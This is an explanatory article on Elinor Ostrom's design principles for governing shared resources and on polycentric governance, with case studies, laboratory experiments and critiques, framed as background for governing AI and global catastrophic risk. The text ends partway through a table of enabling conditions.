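# Ostrom's principles for shared resources applied to AI and global catastrophic risk: polycentric governance and its limits

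## Shared resources and collective action

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people govern shared resources such as fishing grounds, forests, irrigation canals and groundwater. She found communities that had kept such resources productive for generations without dividing them into private property or handing them to a central government. She identified eight features that these lasting arrangements had in common and called them design principles. She also helped develop the idea of polycentric governance, in which many independent decision-making bodies take account of one another under some shared rules. Scholars have since extended both ideas from local resources to the climate, hazardous technologies and artificial intelligence.

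All of this work starts from the collective-action problem, a situation in which each person makes a sensible choice for themselves but the group ends up with a result that every member likes less than another they could have had.

### Ten herders and a pasture

Suppose ten herders graze cattle on one pasture, which already carries as many animals as the grass can feed. If one herder added a cow, it would bring its owner 10 in milk and meat. It would also eat grass that the other animals need, and the lost grazing would cost the group 20, or 2 for each herder. The owner would gain 10, lose 2, and come out 8 ahead. The other nine would lose 18 between them, leaving the group 10 worse off.

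Each herder gains 10 and loses 2 by adding a cow, whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each gains 10 but loses 2 for every cow added, so each ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had added any. A herder who then removed only his own cow would lose another 8, because he would give up 10 and save only 2.

In general, if adding a cow brings its owner a gain of *b* and causes a total loss of *c* shared equally among *n* users, the owner benefits whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, but the group is harmed whenever *b* is less than *c*. With ten herders and a loss of 20, any cow worth between 2 and 20 to its owner benefits the owner but harms the group. With a thousand herders, the lower limit drops to 0.02, and almost any selfish use becomes worthwhile for the user.

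Upkeep poses the same difficulty in reverse, because one person pays and the whole group benefits. If digging a well costs one herder 10 and brings the group 20, the digger gets back only 2 and loses 8, so he would rather someone else dug it. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from others' costly contributions without contributing. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, count both overusing a resource and failing to help maintain it as free riding.

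In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson generalized the problem, arguing that self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small or something, such as coercion, makes them. He was less pessimistic than his readers often remember. As Ostrom points out in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), Olson left open whether medium-sized groups would cooperate, and he defined such groups by how noticeable each member's actions are rather than by headcount. A group of ten herders is therefore better placed to cooperate if its members can see one another's cattle.

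### Hardin's tragedy and his two remedies

Aristotle remarked that people take the least care of what they own in common, and the English economist William Forster Lloyd wrote about overuse of common property in 1833. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where each herder keeps adding animals because the gain is his and everyone shares the damage. His conclusion was starker than that of the earlier writers: "ruin is the destination toward which all men rush". Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth, which he thought technology could not solve, and he called for "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon".

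Hardin presented his remedies as a strict either/or only later. By 1978 he was writing that the alternatives to the commons were private enterprise or socialism, and that people must answer to a coercive force outside themselves. Either remedy removes the herder's incentive to add a cow. If the ten herders split the pasture into fenced plots, one who overstocks bears the whole loss of 20 for a cow worth 10. If a state keeps the pasture in common, it can fine the owner of an extra cow more than the 8 he would gain from it.

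Both remedies have drawbacks. Fences cost money, and where rainfall is erratic, one plot may be lush while the next is bare, so dividing the land can leave both owners poorer. Fish and flowing water do not stay within plots. A state has to know how many animals the grass can feed and who is cheating.

Hardin later conceded some points. In a passage that the Garrett Hardin Society has put online, he writes that, judging from his critics, his weightiest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". In a later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, he also acknowledges that some English villages had protected their pastures by stinting, or limiting each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. But he classifies such "managed commons" as socialism, which leaves no separate category for herders who write their own rules, the people Ostrom spent her career studying.

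### Four types of goods

Part of the confusion came from the word "commons", which can mean a kind of resource or a way of owning it. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into two kinds, private and public. An owner can keep others from using a private good, and one person's use consumes it; neither is true of a public good. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965. Elinor Ostrom and her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, proposed a fourth type in 1977, as she recounts in *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2010), the published version of her Nobel lecture.

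Two properties distinguish the four types. Excludability is how feasible it is to keep people from using or benefiting from something. Subtractability, which many economists call rivalry, is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. The Ostroms treated both as matters of degree.

| | High subtractability | Low subtractability |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resource: a fishery, a groundwater basin | Public good: a weather forecast, national defence |
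| **Easy to exclude people** | Private good: food, clothing | Club good: a theatre, a private club |

A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users and of which one user's take leaves less for others. It shares the first property with public goods and the second, called subtractability, with private goods. More people can use a public good, such as a weather forecast, without depleting it, so the usual problem is that too few people pay to produce it. A fishery has the same problem with its upkeep, and its fish can also run out. Common-pool resources have no upper size limit. *The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, groups the global atmosphere, into which countries release greenhouse gases, with fisheries and forests.

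Open access, by contrast, is a condition of ownership in which nobody enforces rights over the resource. The same pasture could be open access, or it could belong to a group that keeps outsiders off, an individual, or a government. Hardin's herders destroy their pasture because it is both a common-pool resource and open to all. His conclusion does not follow if access is restricted.

Satellite images from two regions show how ownership and grazing practices can affect pasture. Hardin's encyclopedia entry begins with 1974 images of a green patch of 390 square miles in drought-stricken northern Africa. The patch was private, fenced land, and its owners left four-fifths of it ungrazed each year. Outside the fence, where any nomad could bring a herd, the grass was gone. Ostrom and colleagues cite an image of the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia and China had imposed state-owned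 collectives with permanent settlements, and China had more recently divided pasture among households. Mongolia had let its herders keep moving between seasonal pastures under traditional group ownership. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture in the zone had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese pasture and a tenth of the Mongolian pasture.

Private property does better than open access in Hardin's comparison, but in the Asian comparison a functioning group regime did better than both state and private property. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment. The three Asian countries differed in more than ownership, and permanent settlement may have harmed the grass as much as the form of ownership did. Still, the Asian comparison is enough to refute the claim that Hardin's two remedies are the only ones.

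### What Ostrom disputed

Ostrom began studying shared resources as a graduate student in California in the 1960s, when she followed a large group of private and public water producers who were pumping too much from a coastal groundwater basin while seawater seeped in. The producers met in a private association, fought in court and eventually went to the legislature to propose a special district to replenish the basin. Ostrom received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009.

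Ostrom accepted that people can ruin shared resources, but she disputed the claim that they are *always* trapped into doing so. The 1999 review calls such tragedies "real, but not inevitable". Her own laboratory work supported part of the pessimistic case, since isolated, anonymous people did take too much from a common pool. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more together, although game theory predicts that talk without enforcement should change nothing. Unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the police keep apart so that they cannot agree on a story, herders can meet, argue and change the rules. How well they manage this has to be established case by case.

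Ostrom also doubted that outsiders would necessarily do better, and *Reflections on the commons* uses a small model to show why. Two herders earn 10 each if both respect the meadow's limit and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. An authority then fines overgrazers 2. If it has perfect information, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour earns 9 and restraint earns 10, so both herders respect the limit.

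Suppose instead that the authority judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time, so it fines some honest herders and misses some cheats. A herder whose neighbour shows restraint earns 9.4 on average by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both herders therefore overgraze, and each ends with an average of −1.4, worse than the zero they would get with no authority. This fine deters overgrazing only if the authority is right more than three-quarters of the time. A heavier fine would lower that threshold, but honest herders would then pay more each time they were wrongly fined.

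Ostrom's alternative was a contract that the herders negotiate themselves and pay an outsider to enforce. Since either can refuse to sign, neither can end up worse off than before. They know the meadow, and each has a reason to report the other's cheating. She offered this as one option among many, and thought the real error in the debate was claiming that any solution was "the only way." Her version still needs an enforcer, which matters especially when the parties are countries.

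The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists this question for political scientists: why are public goods sometimes provided stably even when the incentives favour free riding? Ostrom asked the same question about common-pool resources and answered it mostly from cases.

### Dangers that cross borders

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as from a severe pandemic or a large nuclear war. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and some of the people who build and study it consider it a possible source of catastrophe. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Whether anything about AI is a commons in the strict sense is a separate and harder question.

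A government can limit grazing within its own country and fine herders who ignore the limit, but no government has that authority over other governments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (2000), a summary of a talk by Ostrom, lists the oceans, Antarctica, the atmosphere and outer space as domains that belong to no particular state. Other dangers begin in one state and harm all the others, which have no authority over the state taking the risk. Ostrom and colleagues describe voluntary assent to treaties as the basic rule for making global decisions, so a government can refuse to sign or hold out for special privileges first.

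The lack of a world government undermines both of Hardin's remedies, since state coercion and private property each need an authority to enforce them. Hardin saw the difficulty himself, writing that everybody uses the atmosphere as a dump because nobody owns it. The remaining option is for the parties to make their own rules, which is why people who worry about global dangers read Ostrom's work on irrigation and fisheries.

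There are obvious reasons to doubt that Ostrom's findings apply to dangers the whole world shares. Village herders usually have a national government above them, which can help enforce their rules or get in the way, but countries have no such government above them. Group size may matter too. Hardin pointed to the Hutterites, a religious people of North America who hold their goods in common, and claimed that shame keeps members honest only until a colony reaches about 150 people. Historically, a village that misjudged its pasture could also move to another, but Ostrom and colleagues observed that at the global level "there is no place to move".

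## Ostrom's eight design principles and the evidence for them

Ostrom first looked for specific rules associated with success. She recalls in her Nobel lecture that her team screened more than 500 case studies from many disciplines and recorded the rules that fishers and irrigators used. They found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about who may take what, where and when. No single rule separated the lasting systems from the failures, so she gave up on specific rules and looked for more general features.

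In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) identified eight design principles, which she defined as conditions that help explain how an institution sustained its resource and kept generations of users following its rules. She inferred the principles afterwards, and the users did not have them in mind when they built their systems. She later thought that "best practices" might have been a less confusing name.

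| | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends. |
| 2 | Fit | Rules suit local conditions, and users' benefits are in proportion to their contributions. |
| 3 | Participation | Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. |
| 4 | Accountable monitoring | The people who check on the resource and its users answer to the users, or are users themselves. |
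| 5 | Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the breach. |
| 6 | Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. |
| 7 | Right to organise | Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. |
| 8 | Nested enterprises | In larger systems, small units govern themselves inside bigger ones. |

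The first seven principles held in all of the long-lasting cases Ostrom studied, and the eighth held in the larger, more complex ones. The cases were mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in eastern Spain and the northern Philippines. The youngest institution was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

### Who may use the resource, and on what terms

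Without boundaries, a group that limits its own use only leaves more for outsiders, so its members have little reason to hold back. Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, set up an association in 1483 to regulate its alpine pasture, forest and waste land. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to any of these, and existing members decided whom to admit. But Ostrom points out that boundaries are not enough, because a closed group can still overgraze its own pasture.

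The group therefore also needs limits on use that suit the place. A Törbel regulation of 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows up to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. The limit is easy to check because all the cows go up to the herdsmen together and are counted at once. The count determines each family's share of the summer's cheese, so a family that hid a cow would lose the cheese it was due for that cow.

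Four irrigation areas in eastern Spain show how much good rules can differ between nearby places. In Valencia, each farmer waits his turn and then takes as much water as he needs, provided he wastes none. Murcia and Orihuela are drier, and there each farmer gets water for a fixed period instead. Alicante is drier still, but it has had a dam since 1594. Because the water is stored, farmers know roughly how much an hour will bring, so they can trade hours at a Sunday auction.

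The second half of the principle concerns fairness between users. If some contribute most of the work and materials while others take most of the benefit, the contributors will eventually stop. On the Bacarra-Vintar River in the Philippines, nine irrigation societies, called *zanjeras*, share a dam. The three that supply 48% of the labour and materials get 55% of the water, the next three supply 30% and get 25%, and the last three supply 22% and get 20%. Robert Siy, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, showed that sending more water downstream would raise the total harvest, but the downstream societies might then have to contribute more labour than they could spare. When he asked members about their main irrigation problems, nobody complained about how the societies divided the water.

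Letting users help write the rules helps prevent rules that miss local facts, or that users resent because somebody else wrote them. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two Valencian canals met in a monastery to agree on water rights, maintenance, officials and fines. Valencian farmers still elect each canal's chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land that the canal serves. But participation can also slow adaptation. Swiss villages that require unanimity to change their rules have adapted more slowly to rising wages than villages with a lower threshold.

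### Watching, punishing and settling disputes

Monitoring prevents hidden cheating, and making the monitors accountable prevents them from neglecting the job or favouring their friends. In Valencia's irrigation systems, the farmers, the guards and the guards' supervisor all have selfish reasons to keep watch. A farmer waits near the canal as his turn approaches, because he loses his turn if his gate is shut when the water comes. While he waits, he can watch the farmers ahead of him and the ditch-riders, the guards whose wages he helps to pay. The syndic, who supervises the ditch-riders, can lose his job if the farmers think he shares out the water unfairly.

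Graduated sanctions keep people from making a habit of small offences without driving out those who break a rule once. In the Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied, most communities hired detectives who patrolled the mountain on horseback. An occasional offender gave the detective some cash and *sake*, lost the illegal harvest, and paid the village to get back his horse and tools. For the worst offences, the village could shun or banish the offender. In Hirano, a detective once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They believed the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. The village had them donate to its school. A fixed heavy penalty would have punished some of its most important families over a reasonable complaint.

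Even honest users will disagree about what a rule means or who broke it, and a farmer whose crop is drying out cannot wait months for a verdict. Valencia's water court has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, without lawyers. The presiding officer questions those involved, and the other syndics decide on the spot, except the syndic of the canal in dispute, who stands aside. In Murcia, which has about 30 irrigation communities, a lottery picks the court's members each month so that every canal is represented in turn. Irrigators in medieval Valencia were ready to fight over water at any moment, but the historian Thomas Glick found that actual violence never matched the potential for it.

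### The government above and the layers within

Local rules do little good if a government can override them. The farmers of Alicante had led the building of their dam, but the Spanish crown took it over in 1739. The farmers regained control in 1840 and waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officers. The Civil War interrupted their control again, and they could not choose their officers again until 1950. A government can also do harm unintentionally. The Philippine Water Code of 1976 allowed only individuals and legal persons to hold water rights, so the Bacarra-Vintar federation had to register as a private corporation in 1978 to keep its water secure.

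That federation also shows why larger systems need layers. The river destroys the federation's 100-metre dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock every rainy season, in some years three or four times. Rebuilding it takes several hundred people about a week. A society of 20 members could not do this alone, but people could easily slack off in an undivided crowd of several hundred. The federation therefore divides the dam into sections and gives each to a team from one or more societies, so that the teams can see one another's progress. In 1980 members gave about 16,000 days of unpaid labour to their societies and the federation, roughly 39 days each, and attendance was about 94%.

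### Why small fines were enough

Fines in these systems were rarely more than a small fraction of what a rule-breaker stood to gain. In the surviving records from Castellón, an irrigation area run much like Valencia, guards and farmers brought 441 successful charges in 1443 and 499 in 1486, and the usual fine was a few pennies at most. Although stolen water could save a whole season's crop, Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators, each with some 25 chances a year to steal, committed only about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, the true rate would be only 3.2%.

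Conditional cooperation explains this better than fear of the fine does. Many people keep a rule as long as they believe that most others do. Visible monitoring gives them some assurance that they are not the only ones holding back, so the penalty does not have to exceed the gain from cheating. About one Castellón irrigator in three would have had an encounter with a guard during the year. The offender paid little and felt some embarrassment, while his neighbours learned that the guards were watching. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again.

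Ostrom's team found no group that used the grim trigger, a harsher mechanism that game theorists often relied on, in which one act of cheating leads everyone else to overuse the resource from then on. The strategy works in models where nobody makes mistakes, but on a real canal, one desperate farmer or one false accusation would end cooperation permanently.

Monitoring is open to free riding, since each user would rather let others do it. The lasting systems addressed this by rewarding whoever did the monitoring. The waiting farmer protected his own turn, the Törbel official kept half of the fines he levied, and in Castellón the accuser received a third. The other principles make monitoring easier. On a Japanese mountain closed until a set day, anyone found there was clearly breaking the rules. A cheap court corrects a guard's mistakes, which matters a great deal if wrongful fines can undo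 cooperation altogether, as they can in Ostrom's model of the inaccurate authority. Users who helped to write a rule are also more likely to see a fine as fair.

### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

In the field these features come bundled together, so nobody can tell how much each contributes. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, separated two of them. Eight people at computer terminals each divided *e* tokens between two investments. One paid a fixed return *w* per token. The other was a common pool: together the group's tokens earned a total of *F*, and each person received a share in proportion to the tokens that he or she had put in. A person who put *x* tokens in the pool, when everybody's tokens there added up to *X*, earned

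*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*) · *F*(*X*)

The function *F* was quadratic. It rose more and more slowly and eventually fell, like the catch in a crowded fishery. The group earns most when the last token in the pool adds *w* to the total. A selfish player goes past that point for the same reason a herder adds a cow. With a quadratic return, *n* selfish players put in 2*n*/(*n* + 1) times the best amount, or 16/9 for eight players. The best total in the experiment was 36 tokens, so the predicted total was 64. At 64, the group would get only about 40% of the extra income the pool could have provided over the fixed investment. In the first rounds, when players could not talk or penalize each other, they put in even more than 64.

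After ten rounds, some groups could talk face to face before returning to their terminals to decide in private. Their promises were not binding, and some people cheated, but joint earnings still rose sharply. The players saw only the group's total, so when it was too high, they scolded whoever was responsible without knowing who it was.

In other groups, players could not talk but could pay a fee to fine one another. They did so often, although in theory nobody would pay. Most fines were for overuse, but some were apparently in revenge. Overuse fell, but the fees and fines cost so much that net earnings suffered. The best results came from groups that could talk and then decide whether to adopt a system of fines. Those that adopted one earned 90% of the possible maximum, even after paying the fines.

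That last figure calls for caution, because the groups that agreed to police themselves may have been more cooperative to begin with. The result for talk is firmer. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment with a similar ranking, in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. It is less clear why talk works. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible reasons, more than one of which can be true: people come to feel like a group, understand the task better, learn whom to trust, commit themselves aloud and establish norms.

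Because students at terminals differ greatly from villagers who depend on a forest, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and his colleagues took the experiment to rural Colombia. Ostrom reports that in five villages the participants could talk after the opening rounds, while in five others the experimenters imposed a limit set at the best level for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the imposed limit took more than those who could talk. This supports participation over weakly enforced rules from outside. That chance of inspection is realistic for a poor rural area, but the experiment doesn't show how well a strictly enforced limit would have worked.

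### Counting the principles in the field

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 studies that explicitly or implicitly evaluated the principles and concluded that the evidence supports them well. Their earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), covered 112 studies. Ostrom cited that version when she wrote that two-thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting systems have most of the principles and failed ones do not. She added that some of the dissenting scholars had read the principles too rigidly. She may be right, but this defence is risky because a principle loose enough to fit every successful system would not explain why any of them succeeded.

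Cox and colleagues also split three of the principles in two, and Ostrom adopted the change:

- Boundaries became boundaries around the *users* and boundaries around the *resource*. A fishing village may know exactly who its members are while its fish swim past any line it draws.
- Fit became fit with *local conditions* and *proportion between costs and benefits*.
- Monitoring became monitoring of the *users* and monitoring of the *resource*. Guards may catch every poacher while the pasture thins anyway, because the legal quota is too high.

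This makes eleven items. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) studied which combinations of these items go with success. They made one change: their second monitoring item was whether anyone monitors the monitors. They recoded 69 of the earlier review's cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. They counted a case as a success only if the sources showed neither ecological decline nor trouble with conflict and trust. By that standard, 39 succeeded and 30 did not.

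Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, and failed cases had 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six features, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Among cases with more than nine, over 80% succeeded in each of the three resource groups.

Baggio and colleagues then applied qualitative comparative analysis, a method that uses logic to find the combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome. No single feature was enough for success. Clear boundaries were common in both successes and failures, so their presence alone does little to distinguish the two. The two halves of the fit principle separated the groups best, since both were usually present in the successes and rarely present together in the failures. Graduated sanctions were the next best. The importance of the other principles depended on the resource. Clear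 membership mattered most where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more in forests and irrigation systems, where people can see what is going on.

Gaps in the data weaken these more detailed results. Only 27 of the 69 cases had information on every item, and 21 had no information on graduated sanctions. The combinations of features associated with success changed depending on whether the researchers coded missing items as "absent" or "present". The case studies may also be biased, because a scholar describing a thriving irrigation system has more reason to record how its courts and guards work. The broad finding that successes have about twice as many of the features as failures do is more reliable than any ranking of the features.

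Of the eight principles, monitoring has the best support on its own from direct fieldwork. Ostrom, Clark Gibson and John Williams studied 178 groups of forest users and found that groups that monitored more had denser forests, even after allowing for formal organisation, dependence on the forest and social ties within the group. Legal protection by itself made no such difference in another comparison from the same research network, where 76 officially protected forests were no denser than 87 others.

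### Objections to the principles

Ostrom chose her lasting cases for their longevity, and studying only survivors risks mistaking their common features for the causes of survival. She knew this, and she examined failures in a later chapter, called her list "still quite speculative", and declined to say that the principles were necessary for success. The sample used by Baggio and colleagues includes 30 failures, so it goes further towards addressing this problem.

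It is harder to establish whether following the principles makes a system last or whether systems that would last anyway find the principles easier to follow. A group whose members already trust one another will find it easier to hold meetings and agree on fines, and herders on a productive pasture can pay for guards that herders on a ruined one could not afford. Controlled experiments have tested little beyond communication and penalties. No one has randomly assigned boundaries, courts or nested layers to communities and followed them long enough to see whether their systems lasted. The principles are therefore useful for diagnosing what a struggling system lacks, but a government that introduces all eight cannot be sure that the system will last.

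Another complaint is that the evidence comes from small, settled communities. In a 2014 reappraisal of the debate, the political scientist Eduardo Araral argued that Ostrom's case against Hardin holds for small, locally governed commons, and that Hardin may still be right about large ones. Some of Ostrom's cases were larger, but they were collections of small communities. The irrigation area of Murcia serves 13,300 farms, and Japanese villages once held about 12 million hectares in common. Both are far smaller than a commons shared by the whole world, so Araral's point still limits what the cases can prove. In the handbook chapter *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, Ostrom herself listed the effects of group size and of differences among users as the two major puzzles still to solve.

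Critics also object that the principles barely address power. An institution can last for centuries because it serves the people who run it. To vote in Alicante's general assembly, a farmer had to own 1.8 hectares, in an area where 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. In the Swiss mountains, men inherited the rights to the commons, and in some Japanese villages only a narrow group of households held them. *Design Matters* similarly criticises later work on community resource management for paying less attention to whether governance includes everyone. However, self-government does not always favour the better-off. In the Philippines, landless tenants founded *zanjeras*, which built irrigation works in exchange for long-term use of land the tenants could never have bought. Under the principles, most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules, but the principles don't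 specify how much influence each person has or what happens to those outside the boundary.

The standard for success in this research is also modest. Ostrom doubted that any of her communities had found the best possible solution. Valencia's system was the least efficient of the Spanish systems, and the Philippine federation could have grown more food with the same water. The cases show that users can keep a resource productive, and mostly keep the peace, for a very long time.

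### What the lasting cases had in common

The communities differed in religion, law and climate, but they had several circumstances in common that do not appear among the eight principles.

In Ostrom's lasting cases, the same people used the resource together repeatedly. Families stayed for generations and expected their children to inherit the land, so people who worked on a canal or pasture would benefit from it, and a family that cheated would be known for it for years. Ostrom also notes that none of these groups had large differences in wealth, skill, ethnicity or anything else that could badly divide them.

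People in the communities Ostrom studied could see much of what was happening to the resources they shared. A neighbour could count cows, notice an open gate or come across a stranger on a closed mountain. They couldn't predict rainfall, but everyone who depended on a canal could see when it was dry.

The people who made the decisions also suffered from the bad ones. A village that overgrazed its summer pasture had less cheese to share, and irrigators who neglected a dam lost their own crops. The communities survived these losses and learned from them. Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get the rules right in such places at the first attempt, or even after several, and the communities she studied had centuries to revise theirs.

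## Polycentric governance and the conditions under which it works

The eighth design principle, nested enterprises, describes small units that govern themselves inside bigger ones, as the Philippine irrigation societies did within their federation. Polycentric governance includes such arrangements and also less orderly ones, in which authorities of different kinds and sizes overlap and none is in charge of the rest. The idea is about thirty years older than the design principles and came from a debate about American cities.

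### The 1961 definition

In the 1950s many scholars thought that American metropolitan areas had too many governments. Cities, counties and special-purpose districts overlapped, and critics called the result a crazy quilt and "organized chaos". They wanted to merge these governments into larger units. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) used the name "Gargantua" for a metropolis with one dominant government, and argued that the existing arrangement might work better than it looked.

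A polycentric set of governments has "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Vincent Ostrom traced the word "polycentric" to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. The centres form a system only to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and other cooperative agreements, or use a central means of settling conflicts. Their behaviour towards one another then becomes consistent and predictable. Whether a particular set of governments behaves this way has to be investigated.

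Lakewood, a suburb of Los Angeles, shows how a contract can connect two governments. It became a city in 1954 and bought most of its services, including policing, from the county. Vincent Ostrom (1991) separates the *provision* of a service from its *production* in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, which reprints the 1961 article. A city provides mosquito control by deciding to have it and paying for it, even if a private firm does the spraying. A government can therefore be small enough to answer to its residents and still buy services from a producer large enough to charge low prices.

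Vincent Ostrom came to think that the original article had seriously neglected the rules that hold a polycentric system together. In his 1972 paper *Polycentricity*, he described independent elements that adjust to one another "within a general system of rules". Those rules were easy to overlook in Los Angeles, where state law and the courts backed every contract between cities.

### From fragmented to polycentric

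Later writers used the term in so many ways that Michael McGinnis, a former director of the Ostroms' research workshop at Indiana University, tried to pin it down. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, defines it in three steps:

- *Structure*: several centres of authority, each able to make decisions for some group, have overlapping areas of responsibility.
- *Process*: the centres adjust to one another, and as they do so they often create new agreements or joint bodies.
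- *Outcomes*: a regular social order emerges, in which people can carry out each task at the scale that suits it and still govern themselves.

A system with only the structure is fragmented. One that also has the process is proto-polycentric, and one with all three is polycentric.

Suppose five towns draw water from one river and empty their sewage into it. If each town writes its own sewage rules and ignores the others, governance of the river is fragmented. If the towns compare water tests, build a treatment plant together and take their disputes to court, governance is proto-polycentric, even if the water stays dirty. By McGinnis's standard, it becomes polycentric only when the arrangement works, meaning that the river is clean and each town still runs the rest of its own affairs.

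McGinnis treats the last stage as an ideal that real cases only approach, like the economist's perfectly competitive market. Since a system has to work before it qualifies as fully polycentric, researchers cannot test whether fully polycentric governance works. They can still use evidence to find out what makes some proto-polycentric systems succeed while others fail. Most writers use "polycentric" more loosely and do not make success part of the definition.

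### Four terms that people confuse with it

*Decentralisation* means that a central authority gives some of its power to lower units and can take it back. For example, a health ministry might let its regional offices choose their clinics' opening hours. The offices have no authority of their own, so there is still only one centre.

*Federalism* guarantees the lower units their powers. The political scientist William Riker's definition, which Vincent Ostrom quotes, requires two levels of government over the same land and people, at least one matter on which each is autonomous, and some guarantee of that autonomy. A country meets this definition if its constitution assigns schools to the provinces and defence to the national government. This is more than decentralisation because the national government cannot take the schools back. But if the country has no other bodies, such as an agency for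 a river that crosses provincial borders, its governments have little occasion to adjust to one another, which is why McGinnis classes a neatly nested federation as fragmented. Vincent Ostrom used "federalism" much more broadly, which is one source of the confusion.

*Multilevel governance* usually refers to several levels of government sharing decisions on the same policy. In the European Union's regional development programmes, the European Commission, national governments and regions plan spending together. The regions are not part of the Commission, and the Union is not a federal state, but all the participants work within one agreed programme. Members of a polycentric system can instead act independently or set up a rival programme. Of the four terms, this one is the hardest to distinguish from polycentric governance, and many real arrangements fit both.

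A *regime complex* is a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Robert Keohane and David Victor applied the term to climate change in a 2011 article, and placed regime complexes between a single integrated institution and a scatter of unconnected ones. The rules on plant genes are an example. One convention recognises each country's rights over the genetic resources in its territory, another treaty pools the seeds of many crops for shared use, and world trade rules require governments to protect new plant varieties. No authority ranks these agreements. They form a regime complex because they overlap, even if governments leave the contradictions between them in place. A polycentric system would require governments to adjust.

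Internet governance is polycentric, but none of the four terms fits it well. Volunteer engineers write technical standards, five regional registries hand out addresses, and network operators agree privately to carry one another's traffic. No central government can take back their authority, and no constitution divides it among them. Most of these bodies are private, so they are neither levels of government nor treaty institutions. They still have to adjust to one another, because a network that ignores the common standards cannot exchange traffic with the others.

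### The police studies

In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the 1961 argument on police departments. They compared small independent departments with big-city forces serving similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalls that they never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones nearby in direct services to citizens, although reformers had expected large departments to do better. McGinnis adds that people in the more polycentric areas were more satisfied with their security and with relations between the police and the community.

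A further study covered 80 metropolitan areas, where many police departments worked but two rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments produced more from given resources than the most efficient departments in areas with few. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom adds that efficiency was also higher where only a few producers supplied radio communication and crime laboratories. The results therefore favour many producers for patrol and few for laboratory work, rather than smallness as such, as one would expect if each task has its own best scale.

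These studies are good evidence against the assumption that many governments in one place must cause chaos. Ostrom saw a similar assumption in world politics, where some scholars presume that only the global scale matters for global problems. She concluded that people should rethink the habit of recommending a single body for such problems, though she still considered global efforts necessary.

The studies cannot show that independent countries would do as well as independent police departments. Every department was subject to state and federal law and to the courts. The effects of good or bad policing fell mainly on a department's own residents, who paid for it and could complain, vote or move. A country asked to limit a danger to the whole world has a reason to free ride that a suburb hiring patrol officers does not. Departments were also not assigned to neighbourhoods at random, and a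 suburb that insists on keeping its own police may have unusually engaged residents, which could explain some of the difference in performance.

Later research has not closed this gap. Baldwin and colleagues (2023) report in *Empirical research on polycentric governance* that scholars have often studied the subject in water and marine systems, where the decision centres commonly sit within one basin or ecosystem. These systems are more like Ostrom's irrigation canals than a group of rival states.

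### Carlisle and Gruby's enabling conditions

Advocates credit polycentric systems with several advantages but seldom state the conditions these advantages require. Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby tried to identify them in a 2019 article that is also a chapter of Carlisle (2018), *Governing Complexity*. They start from the two defining features of such systems: the centres overlap and have some autonomy, and they are ready to take account of one another. They then add seven enabling conditions and link each to the advantages it most directly supports.

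| Enabling condition | Adapting to change | Fitting the problem | Surviving failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres use different rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centres exist at different levels and across political borders | | Yes | Yes |
| The centres' authority matches the boundaries of the problem | | Yes | |
| General rules and norms apply throughout the system | Yes | | |
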